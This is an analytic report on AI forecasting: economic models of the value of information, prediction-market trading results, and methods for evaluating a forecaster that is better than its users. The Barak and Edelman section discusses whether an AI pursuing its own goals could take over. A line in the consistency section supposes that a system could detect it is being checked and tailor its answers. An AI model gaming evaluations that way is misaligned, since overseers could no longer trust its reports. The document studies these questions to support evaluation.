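Knowing more about the facts can also leave a player less sure what others will do. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study "global games", in which each player acts on an imperfect estimate of some underlying condition, such as the strength of a currency that speculators might attack together. They find that the better-informed player can earn less than the poorly informed one, even when the game has only one equilibrium. A speculator who knows exactly how strong the currency is may find it harder to predict what a badly informed rival will do.

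### Forecasts that destroy insurance

Public forecasts can do harm even without a conflict. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that risk-averse people may want to suppress an accurate forecast until they have finished trading, because people can insure against a loss only while nobody knows who will suffer it.

Suppose two shipowners each have 100 million, and a storm will cost one of them 80 million. Each thinks they are equally likely to be the one hit. If they agree to share the loss, each ends up with 60 million for certain. If a forecaster announces who will be hit before they sign, the lucky owner will refuse to share, leaving one with 100 million and the other with 20 million. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, then before the announcement that gamble is worth only as much to each of them as a certain √(100 × 20), or about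 45 million. Each would therefore pay up to about 15 million to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that a community of such people would pay an outsider not to reveal what was going to happen.

The conclusion can change if people can use the forecast to reduce the loss. If a warning lets the victim move enough cargo to halve the damage, one owner ends up with 100 million and the other with 60 million. That gamble is worth about 77 million to each, so they now prefer the warning to insurance without it. They would do better still if they signed the insurance contract before hearing the forecast, because each would then have 80 million. Health and flood insurers face the same question of timing as forecasts of individual losses improve.

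### Rivals with equally good systems

If both sides of a conflict have the same AI forecasting system, both can still use it to prepare for natural events, such as a storm that threatens them both. But any advantage one side had from knowing more than the other disappears.

Hirshleifer gives an example in which foresight enriches a person who alone has it but would be worth nothing if everyone shared it. Each farmer in a community will have 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. The farmers can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit if the harvest is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5. One farmer secretly learns that the harvest will be good. He sells his claims to the 80 units he would have after a bad harvest for 40 units of today's corn, which buy him claims to another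 133 units after a good one. He will have 333 units next year, while his neighbours will have 200.

If everyone hears the forecast at the same time, the bad-year claims become worthless and every farmer ends up with his own 200 units. The informed farmer's profit came entirely from his neighbours. A public forecast is useful if people can change what they produce, for instance by planting another crop. But Hirshleifer argues that the private gain from knowing first will usually be far larger than the gain from better production, so people may spend more on forecasting than society gains from it.

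Trading on knowledge can also reveal it to others. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which traders can pay to learn something about an asset's future value. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price, and those who don't pay can learn from the price. As more traders pay for the information, the advantage of having it shrinks because prices reveal more of it and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from.

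The advantage persists because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the news, such as random changes in supply, which Grossman and Stiglitz call noise. Without noise, the price would reveal everything, and nobody would pay for information they could read from it. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone would gain by paying. No stable outcome exists, so prices can't fully reflect costly information.

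In their model, traders stop switching when the two groups do equally well after paying for the information. If some traders buy it and others don't, the remaining gap in knowledge is

(variance left for the uninformed) / (variance left for the informed) = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and c is the price of the information. If a × c is 0.05, people who only watch the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who bought the forecast. If the price of the forecast halves, the gap falls to about 5.1%. Adding noise does not widen it, because more traders then buy the forecast and exactly cancel the effect. When the information is cheap enough, everyone buys it. Trade then dries up, since people with the same beliefs have little reason to bet against each other.

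If the model is right and excellent AI forecasting systems become cheap, the first traders to use one will profit at everyone else's expense. Market prices will then become more accurate until a subscription is worth only a little more than it costs. The model applies only when every trader is too small to influence the price, so it doesn't cover a single firm with a much better forecaster than anyone else. Such a firm would want to trade slowly and hide its orders, for the same reason that the smuggler doesn't send every boat down the open channel.

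A lasting edge requires something that rivals can't easily copy:

- Secrecy keeps opponents from adapting, but only as long as the owner's actions don't give the forecast away.
- Speed lets a trader buy before the price moves. The bettor who believes in a 60% chance can expect growth of 2% a bet at a price of 50 cents, but only about 0.5% at 55 cents and less than 0.1% at 58 cents.
- Exclusive data can keep two copies of the same AI forecasting system from giving the same answer. A state that can read its rival's messages has an edge that the rival can't buy from the system's developer.

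Hirshleifer describes further limits on what even a unique forecast can earn. Its owner may have little money to bet with. Selling the forecast is difficult because anyone can claim to know the future. Other events can also offset an effect that the owner predicted correctly. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and could have speculated on its effects on cotton and land prices. Whitney knew before almost anyone that his machine would push cotton prices down, but he couldn't be sure they would fall, because many other things affected them.

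### The conditions for an advantage

Foresight gives an advantage over an opponent if it can change a decision, the opponent's own estimate is worse, and the opponent either can't randomise or doesn't realise it needs to. Foresight helps more when its owner can act without revealing the forecast, unless knowing about the forecast would deter the opponent.

For the cabinet worried about its port, forecasts of storms and fuel demand are useful even if the neighbouring power has the same ones. A forecast of the neighbour's intentions is useful if the neighbour's fleet takes weeks to prepare and the cabinet can stockpile in that time. If the neighbour is planning a surprise attack, the cabinet should reveal that it has a good forecaster. If each side is waiting for the other to back down, the cabinet should keep the forecaster secret or commit in advance to standing firm.

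## What acting on forecasts has gained so far

Most evidence about whether acting on forecasts has helped comes from betting markets, where gains and losses are easy to count. There is much less evidence from business and the military. Many of the people who report successes also sell forecasts, and those whose attempts failed have little reason to publicise them.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. His money grew about 55,000-fold, doubling every two weeks on average.

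A real edge could turn $35 into $1.94 million. The bettor who correctly estimated a 60% chance when the price was 50 cents grew her wealth by about 2% per bet. At that rate, it would take about 540 bets, or two to three a day.

Luck could also produce it if enough people tried, because we hear about the one who succeeded and not about those who lost their $35. Suppose everyone's bets are fair, so that the average bettor ends with the $35 she started with. If a share f of them reach $1.94 million and nobody finishes below zero, then

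f × 1,940,000 ≤ 35, so f ≤ 1 / 55,000 (roughly)

At least 55,000 people would therefore have to try before one such result is expected by luck. Fees raise the number further.

Prediction markets have more customers than that. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) counts 2.48 million wallets, or trading accounts, on Kalshi's rival Polymarket up to March 2026. If every wallet had made fair bets until it either grew 55,000-fold or ran out of money, about 45 would have reached that gain. But few people bet so boldly. Someone who stakes 2% of her money at a time at even odds must win at least 552 more bets than she loses to gain as much. The calculation therefore depends on the number of bold bettors, which nobody has counted. If Kalshi's ranking is by percentage gain, it would take more than 330,000 bold bettors to produce six results this large by luck, so luck is a less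 likely explanation for all six.

A full list of Summer's bets would help show whether he was skilled or lucky, since luck is much less likely to explain gains from hundreds of small bets on unrelated events than gains from a few huge ones. Results from after he became famous would be even better evidence, because they could not be the reason he was singled out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Summer said he could not repeat the gain because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were arriving. That is consistent with a skilled bettor losing his edge, but it also means he may never produce the later results that would best test his skill.

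Researchers have tested for trading skill on Polymarket, whose trading records are public. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) compared each account's profit with simulations and classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. Chance alone could explain that share, because the test could flag up to 5% of accounts by luck. The better evidence of skill is that 44% of the accounts classed as skilled on one set of events kept that status on events the researchers had held back.

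*Whether Is Not When* (2026) estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of 13,241 accounts had real skill at betting on when an event would happen, and that almost none had real skill at betting on whether it would happen. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) finds that accounts that profited in the past don't necessarily keep profiting, and that copying them isn't necessarily profitable.

Luck can also look like skill when many bets depend on the same outcome. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined bets on the 2024 US election. In zip codes that voted more than 60% Republican, 50.6% of traders finished with a profit, compared with 33.7% in zip codes that voted less than 40% Republican. Much of the difference came from which candidate traders had backed, since the Republican won. A hundred winning bets on one election are therefore little better evidence of skill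 than a single winning bet.

### FutureSearch's portfolio

FutureSearch's result is more modest. By early September 2026, its Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000, a pace of roughly 26% a year. The Hindustan Times presents this as a real-world gain. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) states that a portfolio of the same size, which the company described in February, was only a simulation.

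The simulation shows how hard it is to use a forecasting advantage on a large scale. The system forecast 153 markets and found 24 worth betting on, but it could place only about half of the $100,000 because too few people were offering contracts at acceptable prices. A fund with $10 million would have struggled to invest 1% of its money in those markets.

Some of those 24 bets were also related. Four of them, with nearly a third of the money invested, would gain if Jasmine Crockett beat James Talarico for the Democratic nomination for a Texas Senate seat. Even if all 24 outcomes had been unrelated and every price fair, luck would typically have moved such a portfolio up or down by about 15% by the time the bets were settled. If the summer portfolio was at all similar, a 6% gain is too small to show skill.

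FutureSearch's system also screens out sports, cryptocurrency and questions on which insiders probably know the answer, as FutureSearch explains in *The Opportunity*. That is sensible for a bettor, but a government can't skip a question such as whether a neighbouring power will blockade a port just because insiders there know more.

The company also claims to beat the stock market by 25% with a portfolio built so that its gains don't depend on whether the market rises. Alexander, who reported the claim, believed it but noted that the result could be luck.

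### Six models with $10,000 each

A trial that names its entrants in advance avoids survivorship bias. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human approval. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money.

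The models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket over the last four of the eight weeks. One of the researchers, Grace Li, suggested in La Nación's *Los traders de IA ya están probando los mercados de predicción* that they did better there because they could choose among all the site's markets, whereas Kalshi trading was limited to a fixed list. They also traded much less on Polymarket, and one model lost nothing because it made no trades there.

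Trading costs explain part of the losses. A model that buys at 50 cents when the highest bid is 48 cents immediately loses 4% of its stake, and the six models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi. The number of searches the models ran had no clear relation to their results.

The trial provides little evidence about the best AI forecasting systems. Its models date from late 2025 and had only basic tools, and forecasts from plain models like these add almost no information beyond the market price. Li told La Nación that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had since made a couple of phenomenal trades. But judging a model by its best trades brings back the selection problem that the trial was designed to avoid. The same model lost 10% on Polymarket in a test with simulated money, but that test lasted only three days, which is also too short to show much.

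### From a forecast to a bet

A system can forecast well and still lose money by betting badly. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied five betting rules to the same stored forecasts from their own trading system, using the same markets and prices each time.

| Betting rule | Bets | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
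| The same bets, with more money on larger disagreements | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 if the forecast is more than five points above the price | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 if the bet passes checks on data, confidence and risk | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same checks, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

The profit in the last row is poor evidence for that rule, because it was only $131 and the team designed the rule itself. The forecasts also did worse than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. They scored 0.329 overall and 0.258 on the 42 bets that passed the checks.

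The second row illustrates a more general danger, which is that a forecaster who disagrees strongly with a market may be the one who is wrong. Suppose the price says 50%, the system says 60%, and the two are equally accurate with unrelated errors. The best estimate is then 55%, so the system's real edge is half what it seems, and a full Kelly stake based on its 60% forecast produces no growth. If the system's typical error is twice the market's, the best estimate is only 52%, and the same stake loses about 1.2% per bet. A system that is only as accurate as the market will therefore make no money if it sizes its bets as though its own forecasts were exactly right.

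Prophet Arena, an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, found that leading language models forecast as well as the market but did not break even when they bet.

The AI company Stair AI claims to have measured the gap between forecasting and acting. During the 2026 World Cup, it ran a contest in which 56 AI agents bet on Polymarket while its software recorded their reasoning and stated probabilities. Stair AI (2026) reports that, over 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. It also reports that in 24% of bets, the agent acted against the outcome its own reasoning most supported.

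The source is a press release from a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, so the company has an interest in finding such a gap. The 24% also includes sound bets as well as mistakes. An agent that gives Brazil a 55% chance should bet against Brazil if the price is 65 cents, even though it thinks Brazil will probably win. The 68% is better evidence, because chance alone would produce a figure that high less than 1% of the time if the agents were independent. But they bet on the same matches and may have relied on the same few models, so a few surprising results could have helped or hurt many of them at once. An agent that finished with more money can also have lost money overall.

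An experiment by the investment firm Elm Wealth more clearly separates having advance knowledge from using it well. The firm gave 120 people with financial training $50 each and showed them front pages of the Wall Street Journal a day before publication, with market movements blacked out. They could then bet on American shares and government bonds, with borrowed money if they wished. On average they broke even, and about one in six lost everything. They were not very good at predicting how the news would move prices, and were particularly bad at deciding how much to bet.

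In 2026 the firm repeated the game with AI models, as Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes. Claude and ChatGPT guessed the direction of prices about as well as five professional traders had. All four models bet too much, although they could explain the Kelly rule when asked about coin flips. In its strongest version, Google's Gemini made an average of 8.3% a day, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, so its money grew at a daily rate of about

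0.083 − 0.533² / 2 = −0.059

It lost about 6% a day and ended with little more than half of its starting money. When the firm told the models to apply the lessons of its book on bet sizing, their bets became much smaller and all four made a profit. The front pages came from 2008 to 2022, so the models may have partly memorized what prices did next, even though the firm told them not to use market data. That might make their guesses about direction look more accurate than they were, but it doesn't justify the size of their bets.

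These failures look easier to correct than bad forecasts, because a few lines of ordinary code can limit the size of a bet regardless of the language model's output.

### Ranking new ventures

The best business experiment tested forecasts, but nobody acted on them. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered every prediction before the results were known.

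The forecasters saw a 500-word summary of each project, without its name or the amount raised so far. About 20 language models compared each pair of projects twice and predicted which would raise more. A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or internet access.

The main measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

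| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects with the money raised by the five that did best. (Elsewhere the paper puts the best investor's share of correct pairs at about 60%.)

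The best model clearly beat the managers, but its lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Luck probably helped the model more than the investor, because the model was the best of about 20 and the investor was the best of only three. In a repeat with 26 other projects and no human participants, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, although the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained among the strongest.

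The managers ranked the projects poorly but did very well when scored on money raised. Crowdfunding is extremely uneven, and the most successful project alone raised about 41% of the top five's total. A forecaster who picked that project could rank the others almost at random and still invest well. This also makes the last column fragile, because the 35-point gap between the managers and the best investor is smaller than the effect of a single project.

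Csaszar and colleagues also found that adding humans lowered accuracy. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. This may seem to contradict the rule that averaging two forecasts helps when they disagree, but that rule only guarantees a better score than the average of the two, not a better score than the stronger one. If r is the correlation between the two rankings, then approximately

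combined correlation = (0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2r)

A result of 0.67 implies that r was about 0.58. The investor would have improved on the model only if r had been below about 0.29, which would have required noticing things that the model missed. Even with the best weights, chosen with hindsight, the combination would have reached only about 0.74.

The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company makes a worse decision because it lets a person have the final say. The warning applies to people who see the same summary as the model. An investor who had met the founders would have information the model lacked. The study also measures how much money projects raised, not whether the businesses succeeded or what a company would have earned by backing them.

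Companies are already buying AI forecasts, which shows that they expect to benefit but not that they have. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes a large American company that gets scenarios for regulation in its industry from the forecasting start-up Mantic. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy, according to Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen.

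### Raven Sentry

The best-known military case, Raven Sentry, is older than today's language models. It was an AI system that warned of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres in Afghanistan. The intelligence staff in Kabul began developing it in 2019, as American forces were withdrawing and losing many of their usual sources of intelligence. Thomas Spahr, an army officer who had served on that staff, described the system in *Raven Sentry*, a 2024 article in the US Army War College's journal Parameters.

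The system combined records of past attacks, some from the Soviet war of the 1980s, with weather data, news, social media and commercial satellite images. Attacks were more likely, for example, on dry nights with little moonlight.

Spahr reports that the system reached 70% accuracy by October 2020, meaning that when it rated an attack as highly likely, one followed about 70% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the share of all attacks that the system foresaw. If it had issued ten strong warnings in a period with 100 attacks, and seven had been correct, it would have had the same 70% accuracy but missed 93 attacks. Spahr judged that the system performed about as well as human analysts, but much faster.

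Intelligence staff used the warnings to decide where to direct other sources, such as spy satellites and intercepted communications. People then judged what the combined evidence meant for commanders, so the warnings did not trigger military action automatically. This is a sensible way to use a forecast that is wrong three times in ten, because a false alarm wastes some satellite time rather than losing a battle.

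The accuracy figure doesn't measure how many attacks the warnings prevented. If a warning led a garrison to scare off its attackers, it would count as an error because no attack followed, as with the reinforcements at the port.

Raven Sentry ended in August 2021, when American forces withdrew and the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The war's outcome depended on Afghan politics and on how long the United States was willing to stay, so better warning of local attacks could not decide it. Spahr also expected future opponents to learn how to deceive such systems.

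### Barak and Edelman's argument

Raven Sentry's limited effect fits a broader argument about how much power foresight can bring. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman published an essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that even an AI far better than humans at processing information would gain little extra power over long periods. Their case has three main premises:

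1. The world is chaotic enough that uncertainty grows with distance. Sophisticated forecasts beat simple ones easily at short range, but the advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, as it does in weather forecasting.
2. Greater intelligence therefore helps most with short tasks that give clear feedback, and much less with long-term strategy. Successful leaders of companies and countries are usually able people, but not the cleverest people alive.
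3. Humans can use AI systems for the short tasks and keep the long-term decisions for themselves.

They concluded that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over humans who had short-term AI systems as tools.

One reply is that many short-term gains can add up to a long-term one. Suppose two states start with equal resources, and better decisions let one of them grow 1% more each month. After ten years it has 1.01¹²⁰, or about 3.3 times, as much as its rival, even if its forecasts never reached more than a month ahead. Summer's 16 doublings on Kalshi are a small example, if they came from skill. But short-term gains may not continue long enough to add up this way, and Summer's ended when the easy profits ran out.

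Another reply is that planners don't have to commit to a long plan in advance. If chance events push a project off course by about one unit each week and nobody corrects it, the errors partly cancel, and the project is typically 10 units (√100) off after 100 weeks. If a manager corrects it every week, it is only about one unit off at the end, again without the manager seeing far ahead. This works only if the manager can undo each error, as with a badly placed stockpile but not a war.

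Barak and Edelman's third premise is a partial answer to both replies, because humans with good short-term forecasts can also accumulate gains and correct their plans. The remaining disagreement is about whether humans would have equally good systems and could act on the forecasts quickly and well enough.

The 2026 record shows that forecasts are cheap and widely available, which supports the third premise in one respect. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. The trading losses also suggest that accurate forecasters can't necessarily profit from their forecasts. However, the venture study suggests that human judgement can be the weak part of the combination. If that is also true of larger decisions, companies and states that keep people in charge will face pressure from rivals that don't.

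There is also some evidence that more skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers's 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a substantial advantage, but it doesn't show that skill helps over ten years, where Barak and Edelman's argument mainly applies. Nearly all the results for AI systems come from questions that resolved within months, so they don't show whether the first premise holds at long range.

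### Unequal access

Veselovsky, who works at a forecasting firm, told AFP that he expected good to come of the technology but was "a little bit scared", because "maybe Russia or China has better systems". A state with better forecasts could accumulate small gains at its rivals' expense.

Veselovsky offered this as a possibility, without evidence, and his company would benefit if Western governments took it seriously. Some already buy from firms like his. Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government. But public contests would not reveal a secret system. A state with a much better forecaster would have good reason not to bet on prediction markets, because the winnings would be trivial to a government and an unexplained run of profits could alert its opponents.

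## How to check a forecaster better than its users

A government with a forecaster much better than its own analysts still has to decide when to believe it. The system can give written reasons, but analysts who could reliably tell the good reasons from the bad would hardly need it. In practice, they have to judge it by its past forecasts. Wars and catastrophes are rare, so the system has the shortest record on the events where a mistake would do the most harm.

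### How long a record has to be

Suppose the system gives a 1% chance of war in each of many crises, but war actually follows in 2% of them. The difference matters to a government that would take precautions at any risk above 1.5%. To detect it, analysts count how many of the crises end in war. They want a test that wrongly rejects an accurate forecaster only 5% of the time and catches this particular error 80% of the time. If p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true one, they need roughly this many resolved questions:

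n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

| Stated probability | True rate | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 150 |
| 10% | 20% | about 70 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

A government that asked about 20 tense pairs of countries a year would need 40 years to collect 800 answers, and its supplier would replace the system many times in that time. The formula also assumes that the crises are unrelated. If they come in groups of ten with shared causes and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 2,200.

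If an event hasn't happened in n opportunities, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 crises without a war, the risk of war per crisis could still be about 3%, so the analysts can't tell whether a system that forecast a 0.1% risk every time was better than one that forecast 2%.

A good average score over all kinds of questions doesn't show that a forecaster can predict rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test in which half the questions are even bets and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the even bets gets a Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but lowers the Brier score on the even bets from 0.25 to 0.15, gets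 about 0.10 overall and ranks higher.

### From frequent questions to rare and distant ones

Skill on frequent questions is some evidence of skill elsewhere, but other questions may call for different abilities. A table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce from ForecastBench's 2024 paper classes 3,353 of 6,402 questions as security and defence, but all except 133 of those came from a single database of violent incidents. The total is therefore less reassuring than it seems for a cabinet worried about a blockade.

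Small errors also grow with the forecast horizon. If the chance of a blockade is 1% in each 90-day period, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If the 90-day chance is 2%, the ten-year chance is 55%. An error that takes 800 questions to detect in 90-day forecasts can therefore become a gap of 22 percentage points over ten years.

A short record may also depend on one event. Suppose an election is evenly balanced, and each of 100 questions has an 80% chance of a yes if party A wins and a 20% chance if party B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes that A will win says 80% on every question and scores 0.16 if A wins and 0.52 if B wins. The gambler does worse on average, at 0.34, but looks far better half the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top system on a leaderboard may have got there by making this kind of bet.

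Users who suspect a bias can't easily correct it by giving the AI system instructions. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system asked to assume rapid progress in AI raises its estimates on every AI question, without really working out what the assumption implies.

### Testing on past events

History contains far more than 800 crises, so evaluators can lengthen a forecaster's record by backtesting, which means testing it on questions that have already resolved. But the answers can leak in through training data, edited web pages and other routes.

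The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have done in 2026. If that question appears in a 2025 test of resolved questions, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had answers that could be inferred this way. Questions about rare events with distant deadlines are especially prone to this problem. A question about whether a country will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve by 2025 only if the war happens, so a 2025 test of resolved questions can include only those civil war questions whose answer is yes.

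Search engines also leak later information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page predates the cutoff, the ranking reflects what people later found important.

A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They couldn't rule out a good guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't help, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models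 can't reliably identify which of their information is too recent.

Even a faint leak distorts the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as something that moves the honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times as large, so

leaked Brier score = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score

Suppose a blockade took place, and the system would have given it a 12% chance without the leak, for a penalty of 0.774. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 56% and the penalty falls by 75%, to 0.194. The penalty is already small when everyone expected the outcome, so leaks improve a forecaster's score most on surprises. Zhang and Stadie confirmed this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. At the highest dose, the leaked outcomes improved the Brier score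 by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

Researchers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models failed this check even on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, where no leak was possible. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, so a sudden jump in scores exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak. Zhang and Stadie found one such jump on forecasting questions, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but their tests could have missed leaks that changed scores by less than 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. By comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was only 0.02.

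### Consistency checks

Analysts can find some mistakes without waiting for the outcome. If the system gives a 12% chance of a blockade and, in a separate session, an 80% chance of no blockade, at least one answer is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. Likewise, a blockade that causes a fuel shortage can't be more likely than a blockade of any kind.

A forecaster who had to bet at inconsistent probabilities would lose money for certain. Suppose the system gives a blockade a 10% chance and a blockade with a fuel shortage a 15% chance, and trades contracts at those prices that pay $1 if the event happens. An opponent buys a blockade contract from it for 10 cents and sells it a contract on both events for 15 cents, which puts the opponent 5 cents ahead at the start.

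| What happens | Opponent receives | Opponent pays out | Opponent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade and shortage | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| Blockade without shortage | $1 | nothing | $1.05 |
| No blockade | nothing | nothing | $0.05 |

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that each look fair at the forecaster's own probabilities but together guarantee the forecaster a loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of forecasts if and only if a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

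*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for systems whose individual decisions people can't judge. Its first tests, on chess, show that a system can be superhuman overall and still make errors that a beginner would recognise. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns doesn't change who is winning. The program Leela Chess Zero was consistent most of the time, but in rare cases these changes shifted its estimate of a player's chance of winning by up to 69%. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold.

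They then asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
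| Totals and records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). The failure rate is high partly because the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation, compared with 20 points for negation. Even so, the last column shows that a system can improve on the check it has prepared for without becoming more consistent in general.

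### Does consistency go with accuracy?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models with ten consistency checks and compared their violations with their Brier scores on two sets of questions. The check that best tracked accuracy was whether the stated probability of two events both happening equalled the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on the first set and 0.71 on the second. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

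Some of the correlation arises because better models do better at everything. When the researchers forced one model's forecasts to agree with each other, the model improved on the checks they had used, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that gives 50% for every question passes the negation check perfectly.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting against each of 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models gave probabilities for 14 related events, such as a share's next-day return falling within a given range. In one especially bad case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent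 model to 19.9 cents against the least consistent. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although all the Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216.

Andrews and Sarkar could also check forecasts for two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score yet. The most consistent model's violations were three to four times as large for those forecasts as for next-day ones. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made its answers less consistent. But the inconsistency almost disappeared when the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities at once, so analysts should put related questions in separate sessions. Even then, a system that inferred it was being checked could work out matching answers before responding.

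Consistency and accuracy can improve together. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small language model to reconcile related forecasts by GPT-5.1, using the reasons given for each. Consistency violations fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. Much of the accuracy gain may come from the extra forecasts, since averaging ten runs of the original system produced about two-thirds of it. A language model without this training, given the same job, removed every measured violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Training for accuracy may also improve consistency. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites an experiment in which training on forecasting outcomes reduced violations, although the training did not target consistency.

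A perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Consistency checks can also raise false alarms when forecasts affect events, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier bank example, a forecast of either a 10% or a 98% chance of a run would be correct if the system announced it. One copy of the system might therefore put the chance of a run at 10%, while another puts the chance of no run at 2%. These add up to only 12%, so they would fail a consistency check.

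### A system that misleads once

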